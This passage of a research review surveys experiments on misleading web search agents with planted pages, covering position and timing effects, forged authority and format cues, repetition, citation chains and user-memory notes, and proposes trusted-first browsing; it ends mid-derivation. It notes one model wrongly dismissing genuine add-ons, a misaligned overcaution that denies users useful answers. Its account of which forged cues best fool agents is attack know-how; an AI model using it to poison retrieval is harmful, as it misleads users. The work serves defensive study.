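Zhu and colleagues ran two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. None of the six setups reached a false conclusion without a planted document. On average, they adopted the false conclusion 54.7% of the time with one planted document, 61.0% with three, and 58.3% with five. The documents looked like academic papers from prestigious institutions, which was the most persuasive pairing of format and source on average, so less impressive pages would probably mislead the agents less often.

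The researchers couldn't alter the search results of Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, so they gave it the documents as local files and left its web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. An agent may trust files from its user more than web pages, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the others. The tests of rank and stage covered only the two open frameworks.

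### Rank made almost no difference

In the rank test, up to three false documents entered a list of results, chosen by relevance to the query. Zhu and colleagues then moved those documents to the front or the back, or left them spread through the list. Average adoption was 66.2% at the front, 65.5% when spread and 64.5% at the back. Adoption varied with position by no more than six percentage points for any combination of framework and model.

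With 600 reports in each condition, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about five points. The spread condition also seems to match the main experiment with three documents, where adoption was 61.0% rather than 65.5%. The differences between ranks are therefore too small to interpret, but they rule out an average effect near the 45.5 points that Xiao and Yu measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

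One likely reason is that these frameworks take in much of each result list. DeerFlow, for instance, saves retrieved documents in its notes and passes them to the component that writes the report, so even the last-ranked document can reach that component. Xiao and Yu's agents could open only two documents after their first search, so rank had more influence over what they read.

### Adding documents after the last search

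The stage test produced much larger differences.

| When the false documents appeared | WebThinker | DeerFlow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 27.7% | 53.3% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 38.7% | 49.7% | 44.2% |
| After the last search | 87.7% | 83.3% | 85.5% |

The averages for the first search and later searches are too close to distinguish. WebThinker's 11-point rise from the first search to later ones is probably not due to chance. DeerFlow's fall of under four points could easily be. The jump after the last search appeared in every combination, with adoption between 77% and 94%.

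Some of that jump could come from how the documents entered the results. In the middle condition, a false document had to match one of the agent's queries well enough to appear, so the agent may never have seen one in some runs. In the late condition, the researchers added up to three documents to the end of the final list, regardless of relevance.

That filter probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If agents in the middle condition had believed false documents as readily as agents in the late condition did, an adoption rate of 44.2% would mean that only about 52% of them had encountered one. In the main experiment, 72% to 98% of runs retrieved at least one false document, although those figures include the first search.

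The filter also can't explain the gap between the start and the end, because the researchers placed the documents directly in the results in both conditions. The conditions differ in how much work remains. An agent that meets a false claim in its first search still has time to find better evidence, while one that meets it after the last search goes straight to writing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research challenges or displaces early false claims, particularly in WebThinker, but they did not test this by making an agent continue its research after it met the late documents.

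Displacement can happen without any checking. WebThinker compresses what it reads into a memory of documents, so an early claim could simply drop out. Compression is a less convincing explanation for DeerFlow, which keeps more of the original text but whose adoption rate still rose by 30 points between the first search and the end. Compression also doesn't always remove early false claims from WebThinker's memory. In some runs with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, WebThinker retrieved a false claim early and recalled it when writing the report.

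Late documents may also benefit from being near the end of the text. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested older models on long lists of records and found that they extracted an answer more reliably when it came later in the list. The variation by position ranged from 5% for GPT-4o to 75% for Mistral Large. The test doesn't measure which of two conflicting claims a model believes, but it is still relevant because an agent can't use a claim it overlooks. Zhu and colleagues' late documents were also last in the list, so their experiment can't separate this advantage from the effect of the lack of further research after them.

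An ordinary attacker would struggle to reproduce the late condition, because they can't know which search will be the agent's last or add a page to the results regardless of relevance. They could write a page that matches the queries an agent tends to make when checking its answer, but it would still have to compete with other pages for a place in the search results.

### True evidence for the wrong question

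*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *Stable-RAG*'s) also tested timing and found that late pages mattered only slightly more than early ones. It planted pages with true information that answered a slightly different question. For example, one question asks how many studio albums Mercedes Sosa published from 2000 to 2009, and the answer is three. A planted page gives the number for 2001 to 2009, which is two, so an agent that answers "two" has used a correct fact for the wrong period.

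In their main experiment, the researchers added ten such pages to the candidates for each search. A ranking program then picked the ten candidates closest to the query, so planted pages had to compete with real ones. Three models each answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with three runs per question.

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the fall was statistically significant in six. In one combination, Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp+, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. A planted page can help if it contains a fact closely related to the answer. In one run, the question asked for the protagonist of a video game, and Gemini found the right character after a planted page named the game.

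Opening the planted page seems to matter, but the only evidence is a comparison of two models. On the xbench benchmark, planted snippets appeared in all 100 runs examined for each model. Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one planted page in 74 of its runs, and Gemini in 2. Across the full benchmark, Tongyi gave the planted answer 27.0% of the time and Gemini 7.7%. The two models may also differ in how carefully they compare evidence with the question.

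People checked 40 of the altered questions and found that the planted answer was wrong for the original question in all 40, but right for the altered question in only 34. Some of the "true" evidence may therefore have been false.

For the timing test, Zhang and colleagues used only Tongyi and placed the planted page at the top of a result list early, midway or late in the run. The agent gave the planted answer in 9, 10 and 15 of 100 runs, respectively. They conclude that late evidence has more influence, but they report no significance test. A simple one compares the early and late rates:

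*z* = (0.15 − 0.09) / √(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.3

Here 0.12 is the adoption rate in the two conditions combined, and the square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two groups of 100 runs. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when *z* is at least 1.96. If timing had no effect, a difference of six points or more would occur about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 9% to 15%, the researchers would need about 460 runs in each condition.

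The formula treats the two groups as separate samples. If both conditions used the same 100 questions, a test that compared results question by question could be more sensitive. Even then, the difference would be significant only if the agent was also misled late on every question where it was misled early. That is unlikely, since the agent's answers vary between runs.

The result is compatible with a modest advantage for late pages, but not with a 45-point increase like the one in MisKnow-Agent. The two experiments are consistent with each other, because in Zhang and colleagues' test the agent could still look for more evidence after a late turn, and the page included a statement that it answered a different question.

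### How people weigh early and late evidence

Psychologists have long studied whether first or last evidence has more influence on people. The best-known account is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in 1992. It describes a person who starts from their current belief (the anchor) and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × (*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*)

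*S*ₖ is the strength of belief after the *k*th piece of evidence, from 0 to 1, and *s*(*x*ₖ) is how strongly that piece supports or opposes the claim. *R* is the reference point the person compares the evidence with, and *w*ₖ is the weight they give the *k*th piece. When someone judges whether a claim is true, *R* is 0 and *s*(*x*ₖ) runs from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).

If the weight were constant, the adjustments would simply add up and order wouldn't matter. In the model, however, the weight depends on the current belief:

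- For evidence against the claim, *w*ₖ = *α* × *S*ₖ₋₁.
- For evidence in favour, *w*ₖ = *β* × (1 − *S*ₖ₋₁).

*α* and *β*, each between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivities to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence raises a strong belief less. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

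Suppose someone is 50% sure that the Tarnwick station began supplying power in 2019, and both sensitivities, *α* and *β*, are 1. An honest page has a strength of 0.5 and a planted page −0.5. If the honest page comes first, belief rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If the planted page comes first, belief falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. In both cases the final belief leans toward the last page read, an effect psychologists call recency. With two conflicting pages, the final beliefs differ by *α* × *β* times the product of the pages' strengths (ignoring the minus sign), or 25 percentage points here.

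When all the evidence points the same way, its order doesn't matter in this version of the model. If two honest pages have strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, they reduce the reader's doubt from 50% to 50% × 0.5 × 0.7 = 17.5%, whichever comes first.

Experiments with people support these predictions for conflicting evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a recency effect that grew when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in value and persisted even when participants received training.

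The model predicts that early evidence will have more influence (primacy) when people read a short, simple series and give a single judgement at the end. They anchor on the first item and then adjust once, usually too little, for the rest. Early evidence also has more influence in long series because people pay less attention to later items.

For language models, this is only an analogy. A language model doesn't store its belief as a single number, and it can refer back to any text still in its context when it writes its answer. The predictions also fit the search experiments poorly. A prompt that supplies five documents at once resembles a short series with one judgement at the end, which should favour the first document, but Xiao and Yu found almost no order effect there. Long series should favour early evidence, but the largest advantage for late pages came from long research runs. Someone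 could explain each result afterwards by assuming that the agent updates its belief differently each time, but the theory would then predict very little.

Other tests that hold the evidence fixed don't show a strong general preference for early evidence either. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) varied the position of one item of evidence and compared the models' stated beliefs. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, putting the item first instead of later would shift a 50% belief by at most about three percentage points. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) adapts a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people who read a list of adjectives about someone gave more weight to the early ones. Chatbots that rated one description at a time tended to prefer those that ended with positive words, which suggests they gave more weight to the later ones.

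### Why some experiments favour early pages and others late ones

The experiments on search agents differ in the task, in what they vary and in how much an agent can read.

| Experiment | Task | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Yu | Short answer, three tool calls | Rank of two conflicting documents | The first result had a clear advantage in most models |
| Shah and Ozgur | Short answer, up to 100 rounds | Whether a false article topped the first search | GPT-5 lost 47 points of accuracy |
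| Pan and colleagues | Long report | Number of planted documents during planning and research | Extra documents did more harm during planning |
| Zhu and colleagues, rank | Long report | Position of false documents in a list | No detectable difference |
| Zhu and colleagues, stage | Long report | When false documents appeared | Adoption about doubled after the last search |
| Zhang and colleagues | Short answer, many turns | Turn at which a misleading page appeared | No detectable difference |

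Xiao and Yu appear to disagree with Zhu and colleagues mostly about rank, probably because the agents in their studies read different amounts. When an agent opens only one or two pages, rank can decide which pages enter the evidence. The best test of this explanation is Xu and colleagues' software experiment, where telling agents to compare all three programs eliminated the failures. No one has run the equivalent test on research agents by restricting how many results DeerFlow or WebThinker can read.

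GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened the right document, so unequal reading can't explain its errors, and rank may have broken a tie instead. Zhu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, could draw on many real web pages, and most reports need more than a choice between two names. This explanation is plausible, but no search experiment has varied the balance of evidence while holding the amount of reading constant.

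When a run is very short, such as when GPT-4o searches once, opens the top result and answers, the same page is both the first and the last it reads, so the result can't show whether early or late pages matter more. GPT-5's failures are more informative, because it sometimes repeated the false claim even though it had read several honest articles after the false one. Early pages in MisKnow-Agent could also affect the conclusions of a long investigation, since 40.5% of reports adopted a false conclusion from the first search.

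The effect of later pages may also depend on whether they contradict the false claim. In the Synthetic Web, at least four honest articles gave the correct penalty for the invented law. In MisKnow-Agent, some false conclusions concern things that don't exist, such as the setting in Gaussian 23, and few honest pages would contradict them. An agent that kept searching might then find only a lack of support, which it can easily ignore. Zhu and colleagues don't report adoption separately for claims that other sources contradict and claims that other sources don't mention, so whether contradiction protects agents remains untested.

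Pan and colleagues' finding about planning and Zhu and colleagues' finding about late pages can both be true, because an early page can direct what the agent investigates, while a late page enters the report with little chance of being corrected. Neither experiment measured both effects with the same documents.

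## How do agents decide which sources to trust?

When pages contradict each other, an agent has to decide which to believe. A person researching Tarnwick could phone the regulator, but a search agent has only what its model learned in training and what the search results and pages show, and an attacker controls some of those pages.

### Trust cues and how an attacker can forge them

| Cue | How an attacker could fake it | Difficulty |
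|---|---|---|
| Domain | Register an address that resembles the regulator's | Cheap for a lookalike, hard for the real domain |
| Named institution | Put the name of a research institute above the article | Almost free |
| Style | Format the page as a scientific paper | Almost free |
| Popularity or age | Claim a large readership or an early founding date | Free to claim, harder if a platform does the counting |
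| Citations | Cite an invented study, or link to other planted pages | Easy, but an agent can follow the links |
| Agreement between pages | Publish several pages that give the same date | Harder, because several pages must reach the results |

The regulator's real domain is the hardest of these to fake, although some reputable sites let anyone publish. Agents favour prominent domains. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the pages agents cited came from higher-ranked domains than their search results did overall. Tranco, the ranking it uses, orders sites by popularity, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. The comparison also can't show whether agents chose pages for their domains or for the better writing on popular sites.

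*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how a publisher's name affects models' choices. Twelve models were given pairs of news stories or research papers with the same meaning but different named sources, and asked which was better. Several models strongly preferred certain sources, partly according to the source's expertise in the subject. They chose papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision. Telling the models to ignore the source had little effect.

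A publisher's reputation usually carried over to its web address or social media handle if these resembled its name, but could disappear if they didn't. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this reliance on resemblance.

When a model doesn't know a site, it may guess the site's credibility from its name. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples from Llama 3.3. The model rated gooddaytemple.com as low in credibility because it knew nothing about the site. That matched the rating by Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that reviews publishers, but the same reasoning would give a low rating to any new site. The model also misjudged migrationcenter.co.uk, another low-credibility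 site, after taking the name as a sign of expertise in UK immigration.

### Government, newspaper or stranger?

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented sources to test which types of source models prefer when no name is familiar. It covered 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building or event, which differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. One table might name a government agency as its source and the other a social media user, and the model had to choose between their answers. The experiment used 7,440 such pairs, each in both orders to balance out any preference for the first table.

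The measure compares the probability a model gives an answer with and without named sources:

source preference = P(answer | sources named) − P(answer | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives 2019 a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that probability rises to 65% when 2019 comes from a government register and 2016 from a social media user, the model's preference for the register is 15 percentage points.

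All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Government agencies ranked highest overall and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either private individuals or social media users. Models also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

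Repetition could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues paired one government table with social media sources that made the opposite claim, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
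| One table that named two users | 6.2 |

Every model switched to the social media claim in both versions with a repeated table. A second user should count for more than a second copy from the same user, but the models barely distinguished between them. When two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government. The repeated text therefore mattered much more than the number of sources.

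Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, originally had a preference of only 3.4 points for government sources over social media, and repetition shifted it by 33.2 points. Telling models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Training Gemma-3-4B further and adding a prompt about credibility cut the shift to 7.2 points.

These models could not search or reason step by step, and had to answer from two or three short tables. Also, when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%, although nothing in the prompt favoured one answer over the other. A search agent can look for more evidence, so the repetition effect may differ in size for such agents.

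A model's stated source preferences do not reliably predict its choices. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of model and source pair. The stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger in 139 combinations, and in the opposite direction in 38. Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-4.1-Mini, which favoured news sources with fewer followers when asked directly but those with more followers when choosing between stories.

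### Authority and style in long reports

Cues on the page also affect agents that do extended research. In the MisKnow-Agent experiments, Zhu and colleagues varied the supposed institution and format of their false documents but kept the false conclusion the same. The table gives adoption rates for the two open-source frameworks combined and for Gemini Deep Research.

| Planted documents | Open-source frameworks | Gemini Deep Research |
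|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

Low-authority papers were less persuasive than high-authority ones in all six combinations of framework and model, but the difference between high and medium authority was small and inconsistent. In the open-source frameworks, format mattered more than authority, with a 23.5-point gap between papers and posts. Gemini, which received the documents as files from the user, responded more to authority, with a 46-point gap between high and low.

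Blogs were more persuasive than news articles, which seems to contradict the preference for newspapers in *Whose Facts Win?*. But these blogs carried the name of a prestigious institution, so they weren't equivalent to posts by a private individual. Format can also change a page's content, because a paper has more room than a post for methods and invented data. Some of the effect attributed to style may therefore come from the apparent evidence on the page.

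### How far models differ

An attacker can also combine several cues. SearchGEO, the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, included six kinds of attack. Each of the 13 models faced 308 cases, made up of the 44 questions under each attack and without one. Three of the attacks forged trust cues:

- A single page imitated a respected institution.
- Three pages of different types agreed with one another but had no links between them.
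- Three pages formed a citation chain, in which a review cited an institution's page and a forum post cited both.

The other three attacks hid text in a page or put the false claim only in the snippet. These attacks rarely worked, so the overall rates are lower than the rates for the more successful attacks. The table shows how often eight of the models recommended the attacker's product.

| Model | All six attacks | One fake institution | Three agreeing pages | Citation chain |
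|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
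| Average of all 13 models | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

Models from the same company could differ greatly, as the two Claude models did. Kimi-K2.6 almost always resisted three agreeing pages but was much more vulnerable to a citation chain. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need both agreement between pages and a source that looks authoritative before they recommend an unfamiliar product.

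In another test of Gemini 3 Flash, repeating the same institution's page up to three times barely changed the adoption rate. Adding different pages that agreed raised the rate from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. In *Whose Facts Win?*, by contrast, a second copy had almost the same effect as a second source. The difference may come from the models or the task, since Gemini received ten web results and wrote a full answer. In both experiments, models gave too much weight to support that was not independent.

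In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked the two most resistant models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. With no planted pages, Sonnet wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills in eight of ten cases, while GPT gave a useful answer in all ten. When three planted pages promoted an invented skill, Sonnet refused all ten times and GPT recommended it all ten times.

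Sonnet was more resistant in this test, but it also tended to reject genuine products. GPT may have relied on memory, which would be little help with an unfamiliar add-on. Ten cases are too few for precise rates, but GPT-5.4-mini also accepted 17 of 18 fake skills in a follow-up test across three assistants.

### What the agent remembers about the user

The same model can also choose different sources for different users. Some assistants store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how such notes affect citations in answers about the 2026 US midterm elections. Six models answered each of five questions ten times under each condition. Each question had a fixed set of ten search results, shown in shuffled order, and one result in each set contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory.

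One note described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. With this note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misinformation article in 54% of answers, up from 24% without any note. The rate rose from 6% to 20% for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 26% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but neither change was statistically significant. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles.

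The Claude models cite more sources, about seven of the ten results compared with about three for the OpenAI models. This can't fully explain the difference in how often they cite the misinformation article, because a model that picked three results at random would still cite it about 30% of the time. The OpenAI models cited it less often than that, so they must have been avoiding it. Opus 5.5 also cited it less often than it would have by picking seven results at random, even with the note.

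Hagar did not measure how often the answers agreed with the articles they cited, and an answer might link to a conspiracy theory in order to refute it. The note also combined distrust of the media with an interest in a theory about the election, so Opus 5.5 may have cited more of these articles because they seemed relevant to that theory, without judging them to be more reliable.

A note saying that the user likes to read a certain outlet raised the chance that the outlet appeared among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. Which sources an agent trusts can therefore depend on the user's history as well as on the model and the page.

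### Recognising, opening and weighing

To answer correctly despite a planted page, an agent may need to recognise a weak source, open a better one and give each the right weight. A model can do one of these well and still fail at another.

*SafeSearch* gives an early example of a model that relied on weak sources even though it could recognise some of them. The study added one unreliable page to the first search's results in each of 300 cases, which covered misinformation, hidden advertising and other risks. Across 17 models, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it chose its own queries, to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini in a fixed search program. When GPT-4.1-mini was used separately to filter search results, it caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the number of unsafe answers. Reminding the agent that websites may be unreliable had little effect.

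The same gap appeared in MisKnow-Agent, where models often relied on documents that they had labelled false when acting as checkers. Checking is easier, because the model reads a single document and is looking for falsehoods. The checkers also had a perfect record by design, because Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that every checker rejected.

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested whether agents recognize unreliable sources by varying how trustworthy a document looked separately from whether it was true. They replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a new document for each query. To make a document look unreliable, the program gave it the address of a known fake or misleading site and changed its style to match. Several open-weight agents still answered confidently from these documents.

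The documents in that condition were factually correct, so a confident answer could be right. The result shows that these agents ignored obvious warning signs, but not that this made them less accurate. Rousseau and colleagues allow for this by giving full credit for a correct answer and partial or full credit for declining to answer when the sources look unreliable.

An agent that doubts a page still has to check other sources. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether research agents check a convenient but false answer against the underlying records. GPT-5.4's accuracy in one research framework fell by 48 points when misleading pages were present, even though the truthful records were still available. The paper uses the term "verification inertia" for agents' failure to consistently find and use the records once they have a direct answer.

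More searching can make an agent's answers safer. In SafeSearch, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers in about 74% of cases when it could run up to nine searches and stop early. The rate fell to 37% when it had to run all nine. Raising the limit alone made no difference.

Bi and colleagues measured all three abilities in HAE-GEO, their test of invented brands with increasing apparent support. They gave ten agents 120 shopping questions, using both an ordinary prompt and one that warned about planted content. Each invented brand had five planted pages. A judge model scored how well the agent recognised the false evidence, from 0 to 2. The table shows five of the agents. Adoption rates cover only runs where the agent saw a planted page, and they include weak recommendations such as "worth considering".

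| Model | Prompt | Adoption, bare claim | Adoption, apparent corroboration | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Ordinary | 37.5% | 35.9% | 1.32 |
| Kimi-K3 | Warning | 10.9% | 18.8% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ordinary | 29.7% | 51.6% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Warning | 17.2% | 33.3% | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 33.3% | 46.8% | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Warning | 33.3% | 42.9% | 1.55 |
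| Qwen3.8-27B | Ordinary | 26.6% | 31.7% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Warning | 25.0% | 23.4% | 1.92 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Ordinary | 59.4% | 65.1% | 0.10 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Warning | 54.7% | 46.8% | 0.22 |

After the warning, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the false evidence better but recommended the invented brands almost as often. Kimi-K3 and Opus 4.8 also recognised it better, and they recommended the brands far less often. Enabling explicit reasoning improved both measures in the two models tested, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. With the ordinary prompt, reasoning lowered Qwen's adoption rate from 50.3% to 34.2% across all three levels of attack.

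Across all ten agents, the warning also raised the share of verified runs from about 2% with the ordinary prompt to 17%. Bi and colleagues counted a run as verified if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not written.

With the warning, the verification rate was almost the same whether the planted pages made a bare claim or appeared to corroborate it. But the adoption rate rose from 28.6% with the bare claim to 38.6% with apparent corroboration, so less checking can't explain the extra failures. The decline in recognition described earlier may explain them, or the agents may have given the better-supported pages too much weight even after checking.

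Agents accepted a false claim and then checked it in only a few runs. Agents given the warning dropped the invented brand in 9 of 11 such runs when the planted pages only asserted the claim, and in 2 of 3 when the pages appeared to corroborate it. These samples are too small to compare the two kinds of attack, but they suggest agents can often correct themselves once they open pages with independent evidence.

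## Does visiting trusted sources first make answers more robust?

A model that recognises a weak source may still rely on it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the test of invented brands. A browsing policy leaves less of that decision to the model by fixing which pages it opens first. Under a trusted-first policy, an agent that starts with the regulator's register and stops there never opens the planted page. If the agent keeps reading, however, the policy moves the planted page towards the end of its work, where false pages did the most harm in one of the experiments on timing.

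No published experiment appears to have compared reading trusted sources first with other orders on the same questions. Luo and colleagues coded 34 security studies of research agents and similar systems, found in searches up to September 2026. Fourteen of the studies tested a defence, and only one of those used source credibility. None of the defence types in their survey is a rule about reading order. The Synthetic Web's credibility scores would make such a test possible, but Shah and Ozgur used only relevance order. The comparison below is therefore inferred from a simple model and from experiments on related questions.

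### Five browsing policies

Suppose one search on the Tarnwick question returns the planted page, the local newspaper, the travel guide and the regulator's register, in that order. The designer's trust list gives the register a score of 0.9 and the newspaper 0.7, and any site scoring at least 0.6 counts as trusted. The planted page and the travel guide aren't on the list.

| Policy | Rule | Opening order for Tarnwick |
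|---|---|---|
| Search rank | Follow the search engine's order | Planted page, newspaper, guide, register |
| Trusted-first | Open trusted pages from the highest score down, then the rest by rank | Register, newspaper, planted page, guide |
| Trusted-last | Open the rest by rank, then trusted pages from the lowest score up | Planted page, guide, newspaper, register |
| Random | Shuffle the list | Any of 24 orders, with the planted page first in a quarter of them |
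| Trusted-only | Open trusted pages and ignore the rest | Register, newspaper |

Search rank is probably the closest of the five to what AI search tools do by default. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that these tools share only 38% of their domains with ordinary search engines, but among the shared domains, they favour those that ordinary engines rank first.

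Trusted-first needs a more careful definition when an agent searches several times, because a trusted page may turn up only in a later search. A strict version keeps all unopened results in one waiting list:

```
waiting = results of the first search
while waiting has pages and the reading budget allows:
    if waiting has trusted pages:
        page = trusted page with the highest score
    else:
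        page = other page with the best search rank
    open page and remove it from waiting
    if the agent has enough to answer: leave the loop
    if the agent searches again: add the new results to waiting
write the answer
```

This version still opens an untrusted page if no trusted one has appeared yet. A designer could require a second search first, but that would take more time. *AION* (2026), a system for work on time series, uses a similar order based on source type instead of scores. It starts with official documentation, then moves to official code repositories, original papers and strong public implementations, and ends with wider community material.

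A trusted-first policy controls which pages the agent opens, but not what it sees in the result list. The agent would still see "2016" at the top of the Tarnwick results unless the software hid untrusted snippets until the agent had opened all the trusted pages.

A designer who wants a model to visit trusted sites first should enforce that order in software, because asking the model to prefer those sites is much weaker. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) studied an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. They gave Gemini 3 Pro 287 questions, with and without a list of trusted domains in its prompt. The list raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%. However, the test counted citations, not the pages the model opened, and a site that isn't on the list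 may still be reliable.

### Where trust scores come from

Rating services are the most direct source of scores, but they cover only part of the web. Media Bias/Fact Check rates more than 9,200 media outlets. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) matched those ratings to search data and found that they covered 20.8% of ordinary results and 18.7% of the references in Google's AI Overviews. A power regulator's register would probably have no rating, since it isn't a media outlet.

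Open lists can also have little evidence behind each entry. *CRED-1* (2026) combines two existing lists of sites with other signals for 2,672 domains, but only 67 (2.5%) have any indexed fact-check. The median domain is 14 years old, and many misinformation sites are long established, so age is a poor guide to reliability. A list like this can help a designer rank known bad sites lower, but it won't include a site that an attacker registered last week.

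Other methods infer trust from a site's links or type. AuthRank, a defence that Luo and colleagues describe, calculates authority from the links between sources. Designers can also rank types of source by hand. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) puts official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, company communications and personal blogs. The ranking is part of a guide for grading agents' answers, under which graders also check whether the source is recent and whether it uses a term in the same sense as the claim. The check on terms matters for Tarnwick, because the regulator may be a reliable source for the date of grid connection but not record when the station first supplied power.

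Every method needs a default score for unrated sites. If the default is zero, the agent visits an unlisted local newspaper last, along with the planted page. If the default is in the middle of the scale, an attacker's new site can rank above an established site that has a poor rating.

When no trusted source covers the question, a trusted-first agent falls back to search rank, while a trusted-only agent has to search again or decline to answer. The fallback leaves the trusted-first agent unprotected on the questions where attackers may benefit most. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of tested responses. Later research attributed such citations mainly to "data voids", niche questions with little authoritative coverage. On those questions, a trusted-first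 agent may have no trusted source to open.

Better-rated sources also don't guarantee a better report. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) added domain trust to the ranking in a system that helps readers judge news articles. The retrieved pages became more relevant and came from more trustworthy domains, but the system's reports matched the assessors' criteria only moderately well. Domain trust rose partly because the system used it to choose the pages.

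### An illustrative model

A small model, with numbers assumed for illustration, shows why visiting trusted sources first could help or hurt. There are two pages, a false one that ranks first and one from a trusted site. The agent stops after its first page with probability *q* and repeats that page's claim. Otherwise it reads both.

- The trusted page is false with probability *t* = 0.02.
- An agent that reads both pages errs with probability *F* = 0.10 if the false page came first.
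- It errs with probability *L* = 0.50 if the false page came last.

The error rates are then

search rank: *q* + (1 − *q*) × *F*

trusted-first: *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *L*

If the agent stops early half the time, visiting pages in search-rank order gives an error rate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 55%, while visiting trusted sources first gives 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 26%. If it stops early only a fifth of the time, visiting trusted sources first is worse, with an error rate of 40.4% compared with 28% for search-rank order.

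| Policy | Errors at *q* = 0.5 | Errors at *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search rank | 55% | 28% |
| Trusted-first | 26% | 40.4% |
| Trusted-last | 55% | 28% |
| Random | 40.5% | 34.2% |
| Trusted-only | 2% | 2% |

Trusted-last matches search rank here because both open the false page first. Trusted-only looks far better than the others because of the model's assumption that a trusted page always answers the question.

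Trusted-first beats search rank when the errors it prevents among agents that stop early outnumber those it adds among agents that read on:

*q* × (1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*) × (*L* − *F*)

Solving for *q* gives the break-even point:

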